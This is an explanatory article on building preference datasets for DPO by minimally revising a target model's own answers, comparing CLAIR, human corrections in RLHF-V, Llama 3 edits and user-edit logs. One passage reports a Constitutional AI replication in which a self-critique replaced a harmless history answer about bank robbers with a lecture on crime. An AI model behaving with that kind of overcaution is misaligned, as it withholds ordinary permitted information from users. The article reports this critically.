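# Building preference datasets by minimally revising a model's own answers

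## What a preference pair teaches, and why one might revise an answer instead of sampling two

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. The text it starts from is the prompt, and its reply is the answer. After initial training on a very large body of text, developers usually train the model further to make its answers more accurate, helpful or safe. Much of this further training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. The better answer is called the winning answer, and the other is the losing answer. The model being trained is called the target model, or policy.

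Preference pairs are usually sampled pairs, in which two answers are generated separately and then ranked. Minimal revision starts from a single answer written by the target model. A reviser, who may be a person or a stronger model, corrects what is wrong with it and leaves the rest alone. The original becomes the losing answer and the corrected version the winning one. Writing a correction takes more work than picking a favourite, and the justification for that work lies in what the model learns from a pair.

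### Imitation and comparison

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The simplest way to improve the model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): collect good answers and adjust the parameters until those answers become more probable. The quantity to minimize, averaged over the collection, is

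$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

SFT trains a model to imitate answers, so it needs good ones, and it includes no examples of what to avoid. People also tend to find it easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of using such comparisons, has three stages. Developers first apply SFT. They then sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask people to rank them, and train a separate reward model that gives each answer a score $r$. They fit the scores to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, they use reinforcement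 learning to train the target model to produce high-scoring answers.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the target model's own probabilities can supply the score:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant; the larger it is, the closer the model stays to where it started. This score, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is the implicit reward. It measures how much more (or less) probable an answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale, and at the outset it is zero for every answer. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the DPO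 loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is small when the implicit reward of the winning answer exceeds that of the losing answer by a wide margin.

Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the winning answer $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as probable as it was, which is a smaller change than it seems for a text of several hundred tokens, and makes the losing answer less probable by the same factor. The rewards are then $+1$ and $-1$, the margin is 2, and the loss is about 0.13. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same if the winning answer instead became *less* probable by a factor of $e^{10}$ and the losing answer by a factor of $e^{30}$, giving rewards of $-1$ and $-3$.

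The direction in which DPO moves the parameters is the gradient of this loss with its sign reversed:

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_l) - r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the winning text up and that of the losing text down. The factor in front starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less. The formula doesn't include the reason the winning answer won, so every difference between the two texts enters the bracket, relevant or not.

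### Four ways to build a pair

The differences between the two texts in a pair depend on where the texts came from. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of building pairs for the same prompts and the same target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the four is the revision method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions).

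| Scheme | Losing answer | Winning answer | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | The target model's answer | The same answer after a stronger model has edited it | The edit itself |
| On-policy judge | One of two answers sampled from the target model | The other one | A judge, here another language model |
| Off-policy judge | An answer from some other model | An answer from another model again | A judge |
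| Stronger Preferred | The target model's answer | A stronger model's own, independent answer | A fixed rule: the stronger model wins |

On-policy text is text the target model would be likely to produce, and off-policy text is text it would be unlikely to produce. The on-policy judge scheme is standard in feedback training and gives two answers written the way the target model writes. The off-policy judge scheme lets a developer reuse a public dataset, but the answers may have little to do with the target model's mistakes.

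Stronger Preferred is a control. Its winning answer is $\text{Stronger}(x)$ instead of the revision scheme's $\text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$. Both use a stronger model, and the only difference is whether it revises the losing answer or writes from scratch. If revised pairs worked well as training data only because a stronger model was involved, Stronger Preferred pairs should work about as well.

### Why stray differences matter

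For example, a target model asked "Why does bread dough rise?" might make one mistake in its answer, saying that yeast gives off oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. That answer can be the losing answer in either a sampled pair or a revised pair.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Losing answer, both pairs | Dough rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off oxygen. The gluten holds the gas in small bubbles, so the dough swells. |
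| Winning answer, sampled pair | Great question! Three things are at work: (1) yeast eats the sugars and releases carbon dioxide; (2) gluten, a stretchy protein, traps the gas; (3) the heat of the oven makes the bubbles expand. Happy baking! |
| Winning answer, revised pair | Dough rises because yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide. The gluten holds the gas in small bubbles, so the dough swells. |

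A judge may have picked the sampled winner only because it names the right gas, but the DPO update also raises the probability of the greeting, the numbered list, the extra length and the sign-off. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment, because the label attaches to the whole answer and spurious differences (those that have nothing to do with why one answer is better) also get credit. The revised pair has almost no spurious differences. Its two answers are identical up to the word "oxygen", so the contributions of that shared text to the bracket in the gradient cancel exactly.

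One bread question will not turn a model into a cheerful list-writer. Over thousands of pairs, a spurious difference that falls at random, with the winner sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, mostly averages out, and its cost is noise. Differences that lean one way are the dangerous ones. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this for log-linear policies, simplified models in which the log-probability of an answer is, up to normalization, a weighted sum of its features. A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*, gives the result compactly. Split the features into core ones, on which the preference really depends, and spurious ones. The DPO margin then splits too:

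$$\beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\big),$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the core and spurious differences between the two answers and $\tilde\theta_c$, $\tilde\theta_s$ are the weights that training has put on them. Spurious features pick up weight if winning answers have more of them on average, or if they tend to accompany core differences. Both conditions are properties of the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not help.

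In an ideal revised pair $\Delta\phi_s$ is zero, so in this simplified model the push on the spurious weights is also zero. Moya and colleagues propose adding the opposite kind of pair, "ties" whose answers are equally good and differ only in spurious features, with the label assigned at random. Real networks don't separate their features this neatly, so the algebra suggests but doesn't prove that revision teaches a cleaner lesson.

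The experimental evidence that DPO picks up and exaggerates slight differences is strong. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) examined a dialogue dataset in which the answers people preferred averaged 79.6 tokens and the ones they rejected averaged 75.7, a gap of about 5 percent. A model trained on those pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as the ones in the data.

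Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Their starting model produced an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, while pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed it (6.1). The model had learned the direction of the difference and moved far beyond both examples. Geng and colleagues see this as encouraging, because it means a model can learn from two mediocre answers if one is better in the right way. But a model can also learn a difference that the person building the pairs didn't intend to teach.

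Pairs in which one source always wins are especially prone to teaching incidental traits, because every habit of that source then predicts the label. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) labelled the same pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model in two ways, by a reward model's score and by always declaring the stronger model the winner. Labels from the fixed rule led to worse results on seven of the eight benchmark scores reported for two Llama models, and on six of the eight they left the model below its starting point. The trained models also picked up stylistic traits of the stronger one, such as its emojis. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, though, because the reward model preferred the weaker model's answer in roughly 30 percent of pairs, so the fixed rule probably also mislabelled many of them.

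Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) give a sharper example in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where they set out to teach a model new facts. Each pair had an independently written reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, which is close to the Stronger Preferred scheme. The two answers differed throughout in length, format and phrasing, but in about two thirds of the pairs they agreed on the facts, so those pairs taught the model almost nothing but style. Standard DPO did not improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve with a variant that reversed the preference on the style-only pairs, using a weight chosen to cancel the style signal.

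Some remedies leave the pairs unchanged. Park and colleagues add a term for the difference in length to the DPO loss, and it works for length. But this only deals with a feature that someone has already identified, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one spurious feature shifts training pressure onto others. It also cites work in which balancing the lengths in the data weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences. Revision needs no list of spurious features in advance, because whatever the reviser leaves untouched stays the same in both answers.

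This protection depends on the reviser making only necessary changes. If a reviser corrects the facts but also adds a heading or a friendly closing line each time, that habit appears in every preferred answer, and little else distinguishes the two answers in each pair. Judging by the bold headings, DPO would probably learn the habit thoroughly.

The idea of editing an example as little as possible to flip its label predates this kind of preference training. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit film reviews this way, turning negative reviews positive and positive ones negative, so that a classifier would learn sentiment and not, say, genre.

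### Three questions for the builder

A preference label only ranks one answer above another; it doesn't measure how good either one is. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, trained on pairs whose winning answers are worth 8 and whose losing answers are worth 6. Making the winning answers more probable could make that model worse. Revision starts from the target model's own answer, so a sound correction is at least an improvement on something the model wrote, but an unsound one adds a new error to the winning answer. Such errors matter especially under the analysis in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), where the quality of the winning answers limits how well DPO can do and the quality of the losing answers matters less.

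The sample revision that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print may not be minimal. It corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also adds an unrequested remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, and in the worked example above it reached the same value whether the winning answer became more or less probable. In a revised pair, the two answers share most of their words and the winning one contains wording the target model did not choose, so a lower loss does not guarantee that the corrected answer has become more probable.

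## Having a stronger model write the revision

In CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, to revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters. GPT-4-turbo scored about 17 percentage points higher on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, so it had a good chance of catching the smaller model's mistakes.

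1. Sample one answer from the target model for each prompt. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that covers many subjects. The sampled answer becomes the losing answer, and nobody judges it.
2. Send the prompt and the answer to the reviser, inside a template that presents the reviser as a teacher and the answer as a student's work.
3. Have the reviser reason in writing about what to improve, and then write out the whole corrected answer. Fixed labels in front of the two parts let a program separate them.
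4. Discard replies that don't follow the format, and discard revisions that are much longer or shorter than the original. Each corrected answer that remains becomes a winning answer.

Revision produced about 29,000 pairs. Contextual AI, where several of the paper's authors worked, has released them. The same prompts gave about 32,000 pairs when GPT-4-turbo only had to judge two sampled answers. Revision lost nearly a tenth of the prompts, compared with almost none for judging.

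D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute most of the length rejections to GPT-4-turbo misunderstanding the template, but some probably had another cause. Fixing an answer that is far too short requires making it much longer, so the filter may also remove some of the answers that most needed correcting.

Truncating answers during training can also make a good edit useless. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cut every answer off after 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. If the only mistake in a long answer comes after that point, the two shortened answers are identical and the model learns nothing from the pair.

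### What each instruction prevents

The paper reports results for only one version of the template, so no experiment isolates the effect of any one instruction. The purpose of most instructions is still fairly clear.

The opening line gives the reviser the role of a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer". The reviser receives the student's answer and can correct it. A model that received only the prompt would write its own answer from scratch, producing a Stronger Preferred pair.

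The reviser must also copy every part of the answer that it doesn't correct. This instruction does the most to keep other differences out of the pair, because language models tend to rewrite whatever they edit. *Reviser* (2026), which describes a small editing model unrelated to CLAIR, gives a rough measure of this tendency. It compares models that write out only the changed tokens with models that rewrite the whole text, at 100 million and 300 million parameters. On test items that involve making a sentence more neutral, copying the input unchanged scored 69.1 on SARI, a metric that rewards correct additions and deletions and keeping the right words. The models that wrote only changes scored 66.5 and 68.7, and the rewriters scored 49.0 and 57.2 because they altered text they should have kept. Three general-purpose models with no training on the task rewrote almost every input.

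These models are far smaller than GPT-4-turbo, and the rewriters did better at correcting grammar, so the comparison is weak evidence about a strong reviser. It does suggest a design that CLAIR doesn't use, in which the reviser outputs only a list of replacements and a program applies them to the original. The program would leave all other text unchanged.

Having the reviser reason before it writes the revision makes it identify what is wrong first, and leaves a record that a dataset builder can read when a revision looks strange. But if the reasoning slips into the corrected answer, the target model learns to comment on its own work, which is one good reason to discard badly formatted replies.

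Another instruction tells the reviser not to mention that the new answer is a revision. Without it, many winning answers but no losing ones might open with something like "Here is an improved version". DPO exaggerates such differences, as Geng and colleagues found with bold headings, so the trained model could call its answers improved even when the user had not seen an earlier one.

The template asks for a corrected answer that is "clearer, more correct, and more engaging". The judge in the sampled-pair experiments used the same three criteria, which keeps the two methods comparable. Correctness limits the reviser to fixing real mistakes, but almost any text could be a little clearer or more engaging, so the other two criteria conflict with the template's instruction to copy.

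### Corrections, rewordings and embellishments

A reviser's edits fall roughly into three kinds. A correction fixes something false or adds something the question required. A rewording changes the words but keeps the meaning. An embellishment adds material nobody asked for. Ideally, the revised answer differs from the original only by corrections.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print a revision of an answer about the relevance of the phrase "A restaurant in Paris". The revision corrects the number of restaurants, but it also adds a remark about the city's culinary fame. Asking for engaging text encourages that kind of remark, which makes the answer neither more accurate nor easier to follow.

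A fuller example comes from distilabel, the company Argilla's open-source library for generating training data with language models. It includes a CLAIR task with essentially the same template, and the documentation page, Argilla's *CLAIR*, reproduces one complete run with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the reviser. The question was how many gaps there are between the Earth and the Moon. The student answered that there are none, that gravity holds the Moon in orbit at an average distance of 384,400 kilometres, and that the distance varies slightly because the orbit is an ellipse. The reviser made four edits.

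| Original | Revision | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| "no gaps" | "no physical gaps or empty spaces" | A rewording that adds an error |
| "a gap" | "a significant separation or gap" | A rewording that adds an error |
| (nothing) | A new sentence attributing the varying distance to the Moon's orbital path, "not the presence of any gaps" | Embellishment |
| A closing summary of two sentences, 39 words | A closing summary of one sentence, 26 words | Rewording, and shorter |

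None of these edits corrects an error, and two make the answer worse. Nearly all of the 384,400 kilometres between the Earth and the Moon is empty space, and that distance is a significant separation. The revised answer still gives the distance, so it now contradicts itself. The reviser didn't point out that the question is confused, which would have been the useful edit.

The reasoning accompanying the revision is also odd. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote that the student had given a clear and concise answer, but then listed three improvements. One was to explain what "gaps" meant, although the word came from the question.

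This is a single run from a software demonstration, with a weaker reviser than GPT-4-turbo, so it gives no error rate. The revision would probably still have passed the filters in step 4, because its format was right and the answer grew only from 150 words to 162. GPT-4-turbo's edits weren't always small either. In the CLAIR dataset, on average only 43 percent of the tokens that appear in either answer of a pair appear in both.

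A reviser can also embellish an answer less obviously, by adding its favourite phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases in research papers, had models draft text for papers and then revise their own drafts in response to a review. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 used more phrases of the form "X, not Y" after revising. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't, but it and Opus 5.5 used "rather than" more often. Tülu 3 8B, a smaller open model, increased neither. These models were revising whole drafts of their own, and an instruction to copy would presumably weaken the effect. But the habits differ between models, so changing the reviser also changes which habits appear in the preferred answers.

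### Choosing a reviser and its instructions

A reviser has to be able to see what is wrong with an answer, usually without a reference answer. *SPaR* (2024), a method for teaching models to follow instructions, relies on a model's refinements of its own failed answers. Direct refinement often didn't succeed, so *SPaR* uses a search. The refiner generates several refinements of the failed answer and judges whether each is correct. If none is, it refines those in turn until it finds one it judges correct. That answer and the original failure form the pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a system of several models could also produce better revisions than one prompted model. However, a stronger reviser is likely to bring in more wording that the target model would not have chosen.

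The instructions can also name the flaws to fix. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a narrower template than CLAIR's, for worked solutions to problems. The template describes the solution as flawed or incomplete and instructs the model to fix arithmetic mistakes, logical gaps and missing steps while preserving the original strategy, such as working step by step. It does not ask for livelier writing. The template is only safe for flawed solutions, because a model told that a correct solution contains errors may change it unnecessarily.

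In *Addressing Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an article for Contextual AI, D'Oosterlinck presents CLAIR as a way to give developers more control over the exact signal in their data. General criteria leave much of that control to the reviser, whose idea of "engaging" decides many of the edits. An instruction such as "correct any false statement and change nothing else" returns control to the developer but leaves every other kind of flaw in place. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how much a revision changes and how much quality it adds, and they say it isn't clear what level of revision is best. They propose testing this with several versions of the CLAIR dataset, each more heavily revised than the last.

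CLAIR's template requires the reviser to return a corrected answer even when the original is already fine, so the reviser rewords it. The resulting pairs resemble the "ties" of Moya and colleagues, except that the label isn't random. CLAIR always labels the reviser's wording as better, so these pairs teach only the reviser's style.

One solution is to revise only answers that have failed some test, as *SPaR* does. Another is to keep a revision only if it is better than the original. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* does this by comparing their utility scores after up to five rounds of refinement.

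In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes feedback on an answer, refines the answer, and judges the new version against the old one. This loop stops when the judge does not prefer the new version, or after ten rounds, and it ran for 3.4 rounds on average. In the paper's example without a judge, the answer became wordier with each refinement. But a judge that shares the reviser's preferences may still approve some embellishments. Cayir and colleagues note that language models used as judges favour longer answers and their own writing, and they try to compensate by swapping the order of the answers and penalizing length.

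Length needs a limit for the whole dataset as well as for each pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reject revisions that change the length too much. They give no exact threshold, but any reasonable one would allow the Moon answer's growth of 8 percent. If most revisions in a dataset grow by that much, the preferred answers are consistently longer. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a smaller gap led to much longer answers. After DPO training on CLAIR pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on one benchmark grew by 966 characters on average. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length. A builder can also drop some of the longer revisions until the average change in length over all the pairs is close to zero.

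### Revising under written principles

A model can also revise its own answers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022. The developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution. The model answers a prompt that is likely to draw out harmful content, criticizes its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and then rewrites the answer. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) replicated the method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the original, which Zhang estimates at 52 billion parameters.

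In one of Zhang's examples, the question is about the most effective bank robbers in history. The model's first answer listed names, beginning with John Dillinger. The critique found nothing offensive in the answer, but then objected that the phrase "most effective bank robbers" hinted at admiration. The reasoning in the Moon example also found fault with an answer it had just cleared. The revision replaced the whole answer with a short lecture on the seriousness of crime.

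Constitutional AI used the revised answers as targets for SFT and discarded the originals. To create preference pairs for the second stage, the newly trained model answered each prompt twice and an AI judge picked the better answer. Zhang followed the same plan with GPT-4o as the judge, but used DPO instead of a reward model and reinforcement learning. The method never paired the flawed answers with their revisions, though it had both for every prompt.

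In Zhang's replication, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer out of the model fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness in conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model also sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeating sign-offs such as "Have a great day! :)". Zhang attributed this to the revised answers, many of which contained repeated emojis. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Zhang did not clean the revisions and retrain.

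If the stronger model tends to add emojis, they could do more harm in a preference pair than in an SFT target. In SFT, the model imitates the whole revised answer, and the emojis are a small part of it, but preference training learns from the differences between the two answers, and the emojis may be a large part of those.

Several later methods pair an original answer with its revision. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) trains the target model to revise its own answers. The training examples pair the model's answers with good reference answers, and the resulting "response improver" then rewrites the model's answers to new synthetic prompts. Each original becomes the losing answer and its rewrite the winning one. A filter keeps only pairs with a large gap in score, which works against minimal revision, because a small but necessary correction may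 raise the score much less than a complete rewrite. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also recommends polishing the current model's output, but it does so to get better winning answers and doesn't argue for keeping them close to the originals.

*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) departs further from minimal editing. The method collects several chains of reasoning that reach the known right answer, has a model list the decision points they share, and has it write a new, compact chain through those points. The new chain is the preferred answer, and each original chain is a rejected one. Since the rejected answers are also correct, these pairs mostly teach the model to be compact and to keep the steps that matter. Among these methods, *SPaR* is closest in spirit to CLAIR, since its stated aim is to reduce interfering differences between the two answers. Cayir and colleagues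 keep to the older pattern. Their loop produces a chain of ranked answers for each question, but they use only the last answer in each chain, as an SFT target.

Following CLAIR itself takes little code. The distilabel task takes columns of prompts and student answers, and returns the revision, the reasoning and the name of the reviser. The sample pipeline, Argilla's *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)*, runs it on ten of the losing answers that Contextual AI released. That pipeline contains only the revision step, so users have to add the length filter and any check for answers that needed no change.

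### What revising costs

Revising and judging each take one call to the strong model per prompt, but they differ in how much the model reads and writes.

| Per prompt | Revising (CLAIR) | Judging two sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the target model | 1 | 2 |
| Calls to the strong model | 1 | 1 |
| The strong model reads | Template, prompt, one answer | Template, prompt, two answers |
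| The strong model writes | Reasoning and a full answer | Reasoning and a one-digit choice |
| Pairs from 32,000 prompts | About 29,000 | About 32,000 |

Model providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Suppose output tokens cost three times as much, answers are 400 tokens long, the template and prompt together take 200, and the reasoning takes 100. The reviser reads 600 tokens and writes 500, which costs as much as reading 2,100. The judge reads 1,000 and writes about 100, equivalent to reading 1,300. Revising then costs about 1.6 times as much as judging per prompt, and about 1.8 times as much per usable pair after the filters.

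The ratio grows with the length of the answers. For an answer of $L$ tokens and a price ratio of $k$ between writing and reading, the reviser's cost approaches $L + kL$ and the judge's approaches $2L$, so the ratio approaches

$$\frac{1+k}{2}.$$

That is 2 if writing costs three times as much as reading, and 3 if it costs five times as much. Judging needs a second answer from the target model, but generating it costs little when that model is small.

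Revising would cost less than judging if the reviser wrote only a list of replacements. With the same figures, and 50 tokens of replacements in place of the full answer, the reviser reads 600 tokens and writes 150, which costs as much as reading 1,050 tokens. Some of the savings may come from revising too little, though. The edit-only model in *Reviser* saved effort partly in this way, and left most texts that it was supposed to paraphrase nearly unchanged.

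Repeated revision takes much more computation. Each round in *Refine-n-Judge* needs three calls, for the feedback, the refinement and the judgment, so an average of 3.4 rounds comes to about ten calls per question. Sampling ten answers and picking the best takes about the same number. Cayir and colleagues compared the two methods with the same model, and GPT-4, as the outside judge, preferred the refined answer 98.4 percent of the time. This result measures only GPT-4's preference between finished answers, not what a model would learn from a pair made from the first and last answers in a chain. After three or four rounds of refinement, those two answers may have little wording in common.

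## Having people write the revision

Eight months before CLAIR appeared, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used human corrections to train a model that answers questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, describing things that are not in the picture. Human judges found obvious hallucinations in 45.9 percent of answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model and the strongest of its time, and in 74.7 percent of answers from Muffin, the open model that Yu and colleagues set out to improve.

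Ranking works poorly for this problem. One description of a kitchen may get the clock wrong and another may get the number of chairs wrong, and annotators then disagree about which is better. Even when they agree, their ranking doesn't include the correct time, whereas a correction does.

### Correcting image descriptions

Yu and colleagues gave annotators an image, a prompt and Muffin's answer, and asked them to correct the hallucinated segments directly. Each original answer and its correction formed a pair. The dataset covers about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing instruction dataset and some written by GPT-4 to ask for image descriptions. The corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects account for 41.2 percent of the corrections, positions for 20.3 percent, numbers for 16.5 percent and attributes such as colour for 10 percent. Actions and miscellaneous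 errors make up the rest.

Yu and colleagues count segments, not words, so the share of text that changed has to be estimated. If a segment averages three words, annotators replaced about 8 words in 64, or an eighth of the answer, and the two answers would share roughly three quarters of their combined words. If a segment averages five words, they would share about two thirds. The roughly comparable figure for CLAIR's pairs was 43 percent. Human editors with one narrow job probably stayed much closer to the original, though the answers they edited were also much shorter.

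The training objective was a variant of DPO that multiplies the log-probability of each token in a corrected segment by five before summing over the answer. It then divides the sum by the weighted length so that longer answers don't score higher because of their length.

The results don't reflect the human revisions alone, because Yu and colleagues made other changes too. They stopped cropping training images, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions, and they fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers. Their ablations (versions of the model with one ingredient changed) give some idea of the effect of each change. The table shows the percentage of answers in which human judges found a hallucination, on two small benchmarks.

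| Model | Any error (MHumanEval) | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| With corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

Yu and colleagues' headline figure is a 34.8 percent reduction in hallucination from 1,400 corrected answers. That is the relative fall in the objects column, from 33.6 to 21.9. The corrections do seem to explain this fall, because VQAv2 alone made no difference to it. But for errors of any kind, VQAv2 alone accounts for half of the improvement (9.6 of 19.2 points).

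The evidence for giving corrected segments extra weight is weaker. MHumanEval has 146 questions, so the gap between 57.5 and 55.5 percent is three answers. Ordinary DPO also did better in the numbers category.

A model can also avoid hallucinating by describing less. The trained model's informativeness, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 33.4 to 40.0, which counts against that explanation. But on another benchmark, its score fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. Yu and colleagues call its helpfulness comparable to Muffin's, which slightly overstates it.

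To compare corrections with rankings, they replaced their data with about 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, a project that trained a reward model on human rankings. Training on 200 corrected pairs gave about the same hallucination rate as training on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs. But the ranked pairs came from another project, so the annotators differed, and the model that wrote the answers probably did too. With 146 test questions, each rate also has a standard error of about four points, so the two rates could really differ.

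Another experiment suggests that using the model's own text mattered. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate went back up from 55.5 to 75.3 percent. It had learned to write in more detail than it could accurately recognize in the images. Because this experiment used imitation rather than preference training, it doesn't directly compare corrected pairs with a stronger model's answers.

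The corrections of Muffin's answers also helped LLaVA, a different model, but less. LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by 5.9 percent in relative terms, while Muffin's fell by about 15 percent, from 65.1 to 55.5 percent.

### From corrected answers to annotated images

Yu and colleagues hoped to replace the annotators with capable models, and others have since used GPT-4V to make the corrections. More recent work has moved away from fixed sets of pairs. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count expert corrections among the early approaches. They prefer to train on the model's current answers, because it may no longer make the mistakes in a fixed dataset.

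They had a model record whether each of 160 kinds of object was present in each of 5,000 images, and they checked samples by hand. During training, a program checks these records for every object mentioned by the model being trained. Each part of a sentence gets its own reward, which is positive for true new objects and negative if anything in it is hallucinated. Text that names no object gets a small penalty, because the model could otherwise avoid errors by being vague.

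That retreat happened with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives the whole answer a single reward. On AMBER, a benchmark whose caption score combines accuracy with coverage, the untrained model scored 76.5, and GRPO lowered that to 69.9. DPO on fixed pairs scored 77.7, and the method with local rewards scored 82.8. Training on fresh answers therefore beat training on fixed pairs only when the credit was local. Yu and colleagues also wanted local credit from their corrections. However, a model rather than people labeled the fixed pairs in this test, so the result is weak evidence about how well human corrections would have done.

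### The edits in Llama 3

Meta used human edits differently for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators compared two models' answers to each prompt, chose the better one and graded how much better it was on a four-step scale. They could then edit the better answer themselves or give the model feedback and have it refine its own answer. Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers, with the edited one first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one.

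D'Oosterlinck and colleagues remark that this process seems aimed at larger quality differences, not minimal contrasts. Meta's account of the purpose supports this. Annotators started from the preferred answer and tried to improve it further, and Meta mentions no instruction to preserve wording. A model that refines its answer from feedback can change any part of it.

For both reward modelling and DPO, Meta kept comparisons graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded samples with similar responses. If "similar" refers to wording, Meta discarded the kind of pair that CLAIR is designed to produce. But it may refer only to quality, since the rule appears alongside the grades.

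Whatever their purpose, the edits may have been small. An annotator asked to improve an already good answer might fix one sentence and stop, and the edited and chosen answers would then be close to a revised pair. Meta doesn't report how large the edits were or how many comparisons included one. The edited and rejected answers, however, began as texts from different models, so they have all the incidental differences of a sampled pair, plus the edit.

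Llama 3 comes closest to correction in its data for tool use, where the model calls a search engine or runs code. At each step, annotators chose between two candidate messages, and if both had major problems they edited one. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Editing kept an early mistake, such as a bad search query, from spoiling every later step. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to fix.

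### Edits that users make anyway

Annotators cost money, but users of writing and coding assistants correct a model's output for their own reasons. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study how to learn from logs of such edits. Each record holds the context, the model's answer $y$ and the version $y'$ that the user ended up with. They point out that a developer can treat the same record in three ways:

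- **As supervision.** The edited text is a good answer, so train the model to imitate it with SFT.
- **As a preference.** The user preferred $y'$ to $y$, so the two form a pair for DPO. This is a revised pair, with the user as reviser.
- **As a cost.** The number of changes measures how bad the answer was, so train a model to predict that number and use reinforcement learning to keep it low.

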